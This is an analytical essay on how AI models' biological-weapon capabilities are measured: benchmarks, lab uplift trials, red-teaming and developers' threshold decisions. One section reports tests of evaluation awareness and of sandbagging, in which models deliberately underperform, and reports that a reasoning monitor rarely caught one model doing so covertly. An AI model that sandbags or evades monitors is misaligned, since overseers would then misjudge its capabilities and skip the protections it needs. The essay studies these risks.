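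*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a smaller benchmark, shows more clearly that models are weak at choosing the next step in a research project. It uses 20 decisions from the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects. Each model gets the information the laboratory had at the time and must commit to a next step. Graders then check its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while the other three models tested each met less than 30%.

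The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When Reilly and colleagues added a one-sentence hint, they found that the models had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it. An expert could easily supply such a hint, but a novice usually couldn't, because knowing what to pay attention to is a large part of expertise. This weakness should therefore limit the models' value more for novices than for experts.

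Each model attempted each benchmark task only once, so GPT-6 Astra's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 48%. The benchmark also compares answers with a laboratory's actual decision, which isn't necessarily the best one, so a model may have lost marks for a reasonable alternative.

OpenAI is also trying out tests that are closer to research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 results that academics have not yet published.

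### What a high score supports

A high score on the virology test is good evidence that a model can answer hard, practical questions more accurately than most virologists when both are marked the same way. This matters because a person who is stuck usually needs an answer to this kind of question. But the score doesn't show that the person would ask the right question, recognise a bad answer or carry out the advice competently.

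GPT-5.5 beat every expert on the virology test, but its answers were uneven in SecureBio's conversations with it. Three scientists with PhDs and 36 years of laboratory experience between them spent about 22 hours questioning pre-release versions of the model. It once proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a real follow-up study that nobody had published. Another time, it misread a paper and defended its false conclusion under further questioning until the scientist pointed out the mistake. A novice probably wouldn't have noticed the mistake and might have spent weeks acting on the wrong answer.

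High scores also lead to saturation, the point at which models do so well on a test that it no longer separates a dangerous model from a good one. When a model fails a test of basic knowledge, we have a reason to think it can't do a harder task that depends on that knowledge. Passing removes that reason but doesn't prove that the model can do the harder task.

OpenAI has largely reached this point with its tests for the High level. GPT-6 Astra scored above the indicative threshold on three of the four: the virology test, a multiple-choice set on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, and a set on finding errors in unpublished protocols. OpenAI thinks the last two may be saturated and is considering retiring them. On the fourth, a set on errors in published protocols, the model scored 45% even with every refusal counted as correct, below the 54% threshold based on the scores of 19 scientists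 with PhDs.

A model that scores 61% on the virology test still has plenty of room to improve, so the test remains useful for comparing models. But it can no longer support an argument that a leading model is below High, because leading models passed OpenAI's 31% mark long ago.

Refusals complicate all these numbers. GPT-6 Astra got 63% of the 60 questions in OpenAI's multiple-choice set right, or 38 questions. Counting refusals and evasive answers as correct raises the score to 90%, or 54 questions. The model must therefore have fully or partly declined to answer about 16 questions and got about six wrong. Excluding those 16, as SecureBio does in its own tests, would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. The expert baseline is 80%, so the model scores well below the experts if refusals count as wrong, but clearly above them if refusals are excluded or count as correct.

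OpenAI's choice gives a cautious upper estimate of what the model knows. SecureBio's gives the accuracy on the questions the model answered, which can be misleading when it answers very few. For example, Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's corrected measure despite refusing more than 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Neither method measures what an ordinary customer can get, because the model refuses some requests and filters block others. The corrected scores are the right ones for rating the underlying capability, which is also what someone would have if the safeguards failed.

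### Do these tests measure knowledge rather than risk?

Critics argue that even a perfect exam would test the wrong thing. Ho and Berg reviewed the biological evaluations of eight AI companies and found that several had published none. Question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg considered the virology test much more informative than the other two commonly used question sets. One of those resembled a science quiz. In part of the other, the model has to find errors deliberately added to a published protocol, although a real attacker could look up the correct version.

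Their main objection is that the exams don't test the physical parts of the work. Some tacit knowledge is manual skill that people acquire only through practice. An attacker would also need a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. Even a perfect score on every written test wouldn't show whether these obstacles would stop the model's user. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) makes a related complaint and calls for precise accounts of how a model would add to physical harm, along with controlled tests that resemble real conditions.

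Outsiders also struggle to judge the tests because companies disclose so little about them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports with a checklist of what they should disclose. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro fully or partly met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any single test, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed description of a dangerous task can itself be dangerous, but Ho and Berg point out that companies also omit harmless details, such as the range of possible scores.

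Ho and Berg found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but they thought this was largely because the tests are so inconclusive. Since nobody could rule out the danger, they considered Anthropic's decision to apply stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 largely justified.

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts most of the critics' premises but defends benchmarks as cheaper and faster than laboratory trials. It concedes that the link between test scores and potential for harm "is poorly understood", and agrees that trials with people in real laboratories are more convincing. But a large enough trial costs millions of dollars and might happen once a year, and by the time the results are in, the company may be selling a newer model. A benchmark costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less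 to rerun. SecureBio compares benchmarks to the test-tube experiments that drug developers do before a clinical trial, which are useful as long as they aren't treated as a substitute for the trial.

SecureBio also proposes a way to connect exams to trials. If researchers record how people in a trial use a model and where its advice fails them, they can look for exam questions that track the same failures. A few trials could then show which of the cheaper tests are worth repeating. This would answer much of the critics' objection, but it's still mostly a plan.

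SecureBio makes the virology test, so it has an interest in the outcome of this debate, but its point about cost is hard to dispute. Its other main argument, that poor results help to rule out a danger, has weakened because the leading models now produce few poor results on tests for the High level in biology. The argument still holds for less capable models and for harder tests, including those aimed at novel threats, provided the model performs as well as it can.

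### When a low score is misleading

A model may score badly on a biology test because it lacks the ability or because the testers didn't bring it out. Better tools, better instructions or extra training can raise a score. More worryingly, the model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and then behave differently. The change in behaviour that matters most for capability ratings is sandbagging, where the model deliberately performs below its ability.

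GPT-6 Astra often recognises tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of its samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest setting. The tests covered honesty and sabotage, not biology, and Apollo could count only the cases in which the model put this in writing. Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's real tendencies. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 reports even more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

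A model can recognise a test without deliberately doing badly on it, so OpenAI checked whether its models could sandbag. It told them to do badly on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. That drop of about 16 points is more than twice the decline on World-Class Biology between the two models.

When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, a monitoring system that read their reasoning caught Sol on nearly all the questions it had deliberately got wrong, but caught Astra on fewer than 11%. The first layer of the monitoring system that OpenAI uses in practice caught almost nothing from either model. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

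OpenAI had to instruct the models to do this, and there is no direct evidence that any of them has deliberately failed a biology test without being told to. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on the High-level biology tests. He worries about sandbagging, though more as a general problem than because of these scores. The drop could just as well be noise, a side effect of training the model to refuse more, or a real loss of ability. Testing a model with its safeguards off helps show whether refusals lowered the scores, but a model that never refuses could still be underperforming on purpose.

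This matters for the failed tests that help keep a model below the next level, but it doesn't undermine the finding that models answer virology questions better than experts do. Wrongly ruling out a dangerous capability could leave a model without the protections it needs. SecureBio considers that much worse than a false alarm, which inconveniences scientists.

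## Do people do better at biology with a model's help?

OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 both concern what a person can do with a model, which an exam of the model's knowledge doesn't measure. Researchers measure it with uplift trials, in which they give some people a model and others only the internet, set both groups the same task and compare the results.

People do much better on written and computer-based biology tasks with a model's help. But in the only large trial in a physical laboratory, novices with models completed the main set of tasks no more often than novices without them. People have drawn opposite conclusions from that result, partly because hardly anyone in either group finished the set.

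### How an uplift trial works

The laboratory trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 with 153 novices. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe it in enough detail to show what each part of the design is for. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.)

In this trial, an independent statistician used a public source of random numbers to assign 77 people to the model group and 76 to the internet group. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may be keener or more skilled than people who don't. The internet group could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, but the organisers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries that appear above search results. Nobody in either group could ask another person for help.

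The task also has to be harmless, since researchers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen. Hong and colleagues chose tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The results are better evidence about risk when the tasks more closely match the skills an attacker would need.

Participants labelled their samples with secret codes, and staff mixed the two groups' samples before testing them, so that graders would not know which group a sample came from and unintentionally favour it. But the participants knew whether they had a model, and this may have affected how hard they tried.

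Finally, researchers have to fix their main measure in advance, because an eight-week trial produces dozens of numbers and a few will favour the model by luck. Hong and colleagues registered theirs beforehand. It was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. They lowered the pass mark for the virus after the trial ended, but before anyone analysing the results knew who had been in which group, so they couldn't have chosen a mark to favour one side.

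There are trials of this kind in cyber too. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) includes one that concerns people with less than expert skill. But OpenAI didn't need such a trial to give Astra a Critical rating, because the model had carried out the attacks itself.

### Large gains on written and computer tasks

The first trials found little evidence that models help. In 2024, the research institute RAND had people plan biological attacks on paper, with and without a model, and found no statistically significant difference, meaning that chance could easily explain any difference it saw. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 that year, with 50 experts and 50 students, found small gains that also weren't significant. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts gained 0.88 points and the students gained 0.25.

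The results looked different by 2025, when Anthropic had novices plan how to acquire biological weapons with the help of Claude Opus 4. The uplift was large enough to contribute to Anthropic's decision to release the model with stronger protections. But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) points out that trials of this type were very small, some with only 8 to 10 participants.

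Their own study had 57 novices and eight sets of tasks, all done on a computer. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. The other 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, worked on coding and longer problems, usually one each, for up to 13 hours. The models included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through, Claude Opus 4.

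Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to just over 17% with models, roughly three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the figure, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so they were about 5 to 95 with the internet alone and 17 to 83 with models. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, so even the low end is a big gain.

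On SecureBio's virology test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, above the experts' 22%. The higher score doesn't mean the novices had a virologist's expertise, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices could submit a model's answer without understanding it. On the molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25.3%, about half the 49.2% that models scored alone.

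People with models clearly beat models alone on only one question set, a general exam called Humanity's Last Exam. But some participants had found its questions posted online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data for it early, so the result isn't good evidence that people and models do better together.

One set, a long virology problem, showed no gain. The internet group scored 58.2% and the model group 53.4%. The organisers had given everyone the published paper on which the problem was based, so a model had less to add. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. The result is therefore weak evidence either way.

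Models also made the novices more confident and better at judging when they were right, though they were still overconfident. When novices said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time with a model, compared with 35% without one.

In a test closer to an attacker's planning problem, the UK AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for recovering a virus. It graded the protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five meant that an essential component was missing. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with a model than with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute also tested some of the protocols in a laboratory to check the grading.

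It didn't publish the underlying success rates, though, and an odds ratio means little without them. An odds ratio of 4.7 could mean a rise from 2% to 9% or from 50% to 82%. Both would be important, but the second would be far more alarming.

Anthropic has since tested experts. In a planning task about reconstructing a virus, PhD-level participants did 1.97 times as well with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In 2026, the company tested 33 PhD-level biologists for its Claude Mythos Preview system card. With models, they averaged 64% of the available marks for plans for a catastrophic biological scenario, compared with 37% for the internet group, a statistically significant difference. However, the graders considered none of the plans fully viable. A plan can score much higher and still fail, because a single missing step may ruin it.

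### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Earlier laboratory trials had ten participants or fewer. Hong and colleagues' trial had 153 novices, who had spent at most two weeks doing the relevant kinds of laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half were in biological subjects. They were therefore slightly less qualified than the person in Anthropic's CB-1 definition, who might have an undergraduate science degree.

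The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 sessions of four hours. The organisers told them what to produce but not how, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The model group could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the classifiers (separate systems that block dangerous requests) switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using models before being randomly assigned to a group.

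Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, or 5.2%. In the internet group, five of 76 did, or 6.6%.

The other measures favour the model group. In that group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. But that comparison excludes everyone who dropped out, and some may have done so because the work was going badly, so it loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment provides.

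Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the model group succeeded. This is much weaker evidence than 22 separate experiments would give, because a person has to finish one step to reach the next, so a group that is ahead early will tend to stay ahead. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that people were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task with models, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished.

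In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, their plain-language summary, the organisers at Active Site drew attention to the positive trend but acknowledged that it wasn't statistically significant. It is fair to conclude that the model probably gave a modest benefit, or, judging only by the measure they had registered, that no benefit was demonstrated.

### What nine finishers can show

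In the main result, 4 of the 77 people with models finished, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, so people with models finished about 21% less often.

To see how far luck could have moved this figure, statisticians usually work with its logarithm, which treats halving and doubling as changes of equal size. The natural logarithm of 0.79 is −0.24. Its standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary if somebody repeated the trial many times, is:

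√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of −0.24, from −1.51 to 1.04, which converts back from logarithms to a ratio between 0.22 and 2.83. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small numbers and got 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of finishing by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

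Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5, whose denominators are the numbers of people who finished. The total number of participants hardly affects it. If the tasks had been easier and 40 and 50 people had finished instead of four and five, the ratio would still be 0.79, but the interval would shrink to between 0.60 and 1.03, which would rule out a doubling with the same 153 participants.

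So few people finished that three more in the model group, seven instead of four, would have reversed the result and made that group's completion rate 1.38 times the internet group's. For a statistically significant advantage over the internet group's five finishers, the model group would have needed 13, a completion rate more than two and a half times as high. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's observed completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

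The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish, which would have made 150 people enough. A panel of subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) forecast 12% and 27%.

In the trial, the model group did 1.4 percentage points worse, and a 95% interval suited to small samples runs from roughly 10 points worse to 7 points better. The 15-point gain that forecasters predicted is well outside that interval, but a doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to about 13%, is just inside it. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't enable a large share of novices to do this work, but poor evidence on whether they doubled a small chance of success.

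A doubling would still matter if enough people tried.

### Why did the gains shrink in the laboratory?

The models were weaker than today's, which may be why so few people in the model group finished. But the models' age can't explain the gap between results on paper and in the laboratory, because the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' novices more than tripled with models of the same generation, some of them identical.

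This is partly because the user has to do more in a laboratory than in a written task. The model can produce the entire answer to a written task, so the person only has to submit it. In a laboratory, the person has to describe the problem, recognise bad advice, carry out the good advice and notice when something has gone wrong. They can lose the benefit of the model's help by failing at any of these steps.

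Some of the evidence fits what many people assume, that the difficulty lies in the hands-on skill that comes only with practice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because it's easier to copy a technique from a video than from written text. Between the second week and the eighth, people in the model group also lost confidence in the models, while people in the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

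The results for individual tasks don't fit so well. Growing cells depends heavily on careful handling and a trained eye, and Hong and colleagues had expected novices to struggle. More than half of the internet group succeeded, and models seemed to help most with this task. Novices did much worse at assembling DNA, even though it begins with a problem they could solve entirely on a computer.

Researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back through the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), reports that the models often gave wrong advice about which pieces of DNA to use. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who had ordered materials as having chosen correctly, but many had ordered several options, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones.

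By the last attempt recorded in their notebooks, 27 of the 60 people were using pieces that couldn't work, and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. The other 29 could have succeeded, and 12 did. On the original count, about 21% of people with the right materials managed the hands-on part. On the new count, 41% did, which is respectable for beginners working without a teacher.

The 41% is probably too optimistic for the group as a whole. As Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, the people who spotted the right pieces may have been more capable, and the others might have failed at the bench anyway. Bad advice from the model also can't fully explain why the model group did no better, since the internet group ordered the correct materials at a similar rate without a model. Still, about half of those who ordered materials would have failed however skilled they were at the bench.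 *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and warns biosecurity professionals against relying on attackers' inexperience as a defence at all.

This is a different kind of obstacle from clumsy hands. A better model can remove it without the user learning anything.

Participants may also have used the models badly. They had only four hours of training, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment can help a model work out what went wrong. However, neither the amount of use nor the number of images predicted success at growing cells. If poor use were the main problem, one might expect the heaviest users to have done best.

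The UK AI Security Institute saw the opposite pattern in its laboratory studies, where novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Neither pattern proves much about cause, since people may use a model a lot because they are motivated or because they are stuck. The institute also reports that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, but it gives no success rates or comparison group, so the statement doesn't establish uplift.

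More knowledgeable users might gain more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology could benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. OpenAI's 2024 results also suggest this. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect, but experience varied little among their participants, 84% of whom were in the bottom third of the scale. A laboratory trial with master's students or working biologists would help settle this, but none seems to have appeared yet.

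### Do the results apply to newer models?

Positive results stay relevant to newer models for longer than negative ones. If novices wrote much better protocols with mid-2025 models, novices can presumably do so with late-2026 models too, unless safeguards now interfere. A failure to find uplift in 2025 doesn't show that a model released a year later provides none.

GPT-5 became available on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the laboratory trial's final session, so hardly any participants had time to benefit from either. By the time the paper came out in February 2026, many people had stopped using the models it described.

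Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle badly worded questions much better. The second improvement may matter more for novices, who often don't know the right words. Rodriguez and colleagues expect future trials to find greater uplift. That is a reasonable inference, but novices need more than correct advice, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with a 2026 model. No published trial of that kind supported OpenAI's firmer wording about its GPT-6.2 models in November.

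The old trial doesn't show that the earlier models were safe either. Participants' models included Claude Opus 4, and the results from 153 people over eight weeks did not rule out a doubling of the chance of success. Anthropic's precautions with that model therefore remained defensible.

Some of the trial's findings will remain useful. Experts had disagreed widely about how well novices could do without AI, and the trial provides a measured figure for one set of tasks. The organisers also learned to choose tasks that more people can finish, or to give participants more time.

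In reflections published by METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's organisers proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests in between. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, two well-known biology benchmarks. Staff were harder to find than money, and the trial took four people more than a year. This schedule works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do for models that anyone can download.

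Twice-yearly trials with novices would still leave out experts, who matter most for the levels above High and CB-1. To test whether a model helps a team of experts design something new, researchers would have to recruit such teams, decide what counts as success on a task nobody has done before, and supervise work that could itself be dangerous. The same organiser thinks such studies are feasible but substantially harder, and wants researchers to begin piloting them now.

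Even a large uplift among novices wouldn't raise the risk of an outbreak by the same factor. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. They presumably expect other obstacles to stop many of the people a model had helped. But doubling that risk would be very serious, and a trial in which nine participants finished would have had little chance of measuring a fivefold uplift precisely.

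## Has any model reached the level above, for novel biological threats?

No developer says that its models have reached this level, but some may be close. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but wrote that the model could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards. Anthropic had changed the definition of CB-2 two weeks earlier.

Both higher levels mainly concern novel threats, which nobody can safely test from start to finish. Testers split the work into parts, such as predicting the effects of a biological change or planning a long project, and test each part on something harmless. They then have to judge how much of the whole task a model could do.

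### Predicting and designing on a computer

Anthropic ran two of its tests of Mythos 5 with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. Both tests use unpublished data, so the model is very unlikely to have seen the answers during training.

In one, the model gets RNA sequences (RNA is a close chemical relative of DNA), each with a number from a laboratory measurement, but isn't told what the number measures. It has to find the pattern, predict the numbers for other sequences, and design new sequences that should score as high as possible. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from the top end of the US job market for machine learning in biology, who had two to three hours to do it.

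Mythos 5 made eight attempts, each with about two hours of computing. Its average prediction score was above the 90th percentile of the human scores. For design, its average was above the 75th percentile and about level with Mythos Preview's, and one attempt beat the best human. Anthropic concluded that the model matches top performers in the US job market on this kind of task. However, the design score counts only the best sequence in each attempt, which Dyno could identify because it had a way to score them all. Someone without that would have to make and measure the sequences.

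Anthropic also gave the models much more computing time and graded reports on eight earlier attempts. Mythos 5 improved on most measures and did better than the other models on them. This matters because in real design work, the results of one experiment guide the next.

The other Dyno test uses a harmless virus that carries genes into cells for gene therapy. The model estimates how likely each of 1,000 altered versions of the virus's outer shell is to assemble properly. The test has no human baseline and instead compares models with ESM-2, a publicly available AI model trained on proteins. Every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6 has beaten ESM-2. Anthropic was more impressed by the results when it supplied training data from a different variety of the virus. Earlier models did worse with this data than without it, while Mythos 5 did about equally well either way. Anthropic took this as a sign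 of better scientific judgement.

Anthropic describes both tests as "necessary but insufficient" indicators. A model that fails them probably can't design novel biological sequences, but one that passes may be nowhere near designing a working pathogen, which has many more properties that all affect one another.

OpenAI's newer tests, which Turner quotes from the GPT-6.2 system card, are closer to original research. In one of them, Bio-Probe, a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. Researchers could use a model that did this well to decide which ideas to drop before spending months on them. But Bio-Probe is small, with only 21 results from seven academics. If each were a yes-or-no question, someone tossing a coin would get at least 14 right about 9% of the time.

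In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to devise a new computational method for a prediction task, such as estimating a protein's stability. OpenAI grades accuracy and novelty separately because a model could predict accurately by reusing a standard method, or devise an original method that doesn't work. OpenAI reasons that scientific creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate, and that a test built around known dangers would miss them.

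Both tests are exploratory. Looking at all of OpenAI's Critical-level biology tests, Mowshowitz sees only small net progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Running a laboratory in simulation

A model can also reach Critical by running the laboratory work from start to finish on its own. Sequitur Research tested GPT-6.2 Astra on this kind of work in a simulated laboratory. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of the results, which would take several weeks in a real laboratory. It had to plan the experiment, operate the instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no human guidance once a run had started.

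OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a threshold for a concerning score on this test, so it has little basis for deciding whether a model has reached Critical by this route.

The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, which few attackers have. A simulated laboratory also includes only the problems its designers thought of, and experts are not very good at foreseeing what will go wrong. The organisers of the eight-week trial with novices misjudged which tasks would be hardest, even though they were running a real laboratory.

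### Could a model replace a specialist?

Anthropic's strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise with a beneficial aim, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using AI models, and each pair had 16 hours to write a complete strategy with the help of Mythos 5. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, two of them world leaders in the field, and the other three were general microbiologists. When independent experts graded the strategies, two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

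This is close to what CB-2 describes, a capable team that no longer needs a world-leading specialist because it has the model. With only six teams, the exercise can't show that the generalists were better, because they would take the top two places by chance one time in five. Anthropic claims only that the model seems to have removed the specialists' advantage. That claim is still open to doubt because every team had the model, so nobody knows how big the specialists' advantage on this task would have been without it, or whether they would have had one.

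The graders also estimated that without AI, the teams would have needed 40 to 95 working days, or 72.5 on average, to produce what they wrote in two. That is a 36-fold speed-up, but it depends on the graders' guess from reading the finished documents. The exercise ended with written strategies, and nobody tried them on a plant.

Anthropic also ran an exercise about a catastrophic biological scenario, with five teams that each had a PhD biologist, an operational expert and a skilled AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but stress-testing revealed critical gaps in every plan. A similar exercise with chemists produced moderate uplift and plans that looked plausible on paper but ran into practical problems the model couldn't solve.

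### What expert red-teamers found

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model under controlled conditions, then rate what they got. Their ratings are more subjective than a test score, but the specialists can follow up on a suspicious answer and probe for things that nobody thought to include in a test.

Anthropic's red-teamers described Mythos 5 as the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. But the red-teamers repeatedly had to make it revise or withdraw over-optimistic plans. It tended to propose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and it occasionally made basic errors that would have ruined a project if nobody had caught them. A Deloitte team found that the model often identified a scientific flaw in a request and carried out the request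 anyway. Chemists complained that it presented invented figures as confidently as real ones, so the only way to tell them apart was to redo the calculation.

OpenAI used red-teaming to test the narrower question of whether a model can come up with a new threat. It invited two leading experts in pandemic science to question a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards in a secure setting. They kept their prompts minimal and open-ended to imitate someone without specialised knowledge who is looking for dangerous ideas. They concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and struggles to combine known concepts into anything creative or new. OpenAI withheld the specific findings because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas.

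Anthropic's testers had said much the same about Mythos 5. It reliably extended and recombined published work but rarely produced anything they considered new. Experts working for two companies found the same weakness in different models, which is probably the best evidence that neither has reached the higher level.

OpenAI's exercise is weaker evidence about experts, though, because it imitated an adversary without specialised knowledge. The definition of Critical that involves a human user is about an expert, who may already have the idea and want help only with developing it. Anthropic's chemistry tests suggest that an expert would also get more out of the model, since its performance rose with the user's expertise. And as with any poor result, sandbagging is hard to rule out.

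Mowshowitz doubts that the GPT-6.2 models deserve a Critical rating in biology, but he is "not so confident that they don't". He would worry more if OpenAI hadn't already rated them Critical for cyber, presumably because that rating brings strict safeguards. His uncertainty seems right, because OpenAI's evidence against a Critical rating in biology includes a pilot exercise with two experts, and its laboratory test has no threshold.

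### Why Anthropic decided against CB-2

Anthropic found this decision much less clear than earlier ones because it places Mythos 5 near the border of CB-2. It thinks the model can probably speed up a well-resourced expert team working on a novel weapon and materially improve the team's chances of success. It also thinks the model may be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas.

The two weaknesses that counted most against a CB-2 verdict were a lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgement. The model tends to accept whatever framing the user gives it and misses how errors build up over a long project. A team hires a world-leading specialist largely for originality and judgement, so a model that lacks both isn't much of a replacement. The decision is therefore reasonable under the new definition.

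Mowshowitz isn't persuaded by the point about judgement. He argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that a group might be stuck on one specific technical problem, and that a model with no strategic sense could still solve it, perhaps in a single conversation.

Anthropic's other reasons are weaker. It couldn't check whether the model's biological designs would work, but that isn't evidence that they would fail. It also argues that models tend to do worse in real work than in tests, which is plausible, and Anthropic has seen this happen in software engineering. Finally, it argues that getting the best out of models takes a lot of expertise in both science and AI. That isn't very reassuring at CB-2, because the well-funded team in the definition could presumably hire someone with AI expertise.

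Some of the weaknesses may also be easy to fix. Anthropic expects that better tools and instructions could make the model less likely to invent citations or lose track of requirements in long sessions.

### The new definition of CB-2

Anthropic changed its definition of the CB-2 threshold on 26 May 2026. Previously, a model reached CB-2 if it could "significantly help" threat actors with novel weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Now it has to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic uses the new wording and says that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the threshold.

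Under the old wording, an admission of significant uplift would have strongly supported a CB-2 verdict, but it might not have been enough. The old definition also required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's earlier assessment of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires only consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new definition therefore sets a higher bar for the kind of help a model gives but a lower one for damage. Mythos 5 seems to meet the old requirement for help, but it's unclear whether it would have met the old requirement for damage.

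Anthropic briefly explained that it made the revision "to better track the threat model of concern". A sensible argument for the change is that almost any good research tool significantly helps experts, so the old wording could have covered a model that merely saved them time. Lacking a specialist is a more serious obstacle because it can stop a project altogether.

Anthropic was presumably already testing Mythos 5 when it changed the definition, which makes the timing awkward. There is no public evidence that the test results prompted the change, and Anthropic restricted the model's biological capabilities anyway. But the company wrote the definition, ran or commissioned the tests and made the decision. The Next Web points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the risk reports but had not done so for the August one.

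Mowshowitz accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but he objects that the new definition leaves out other ways a model could help someone build a novel weapon. More generally, he wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, since the purpose of setting it in advance is to bind them later. He still thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions.

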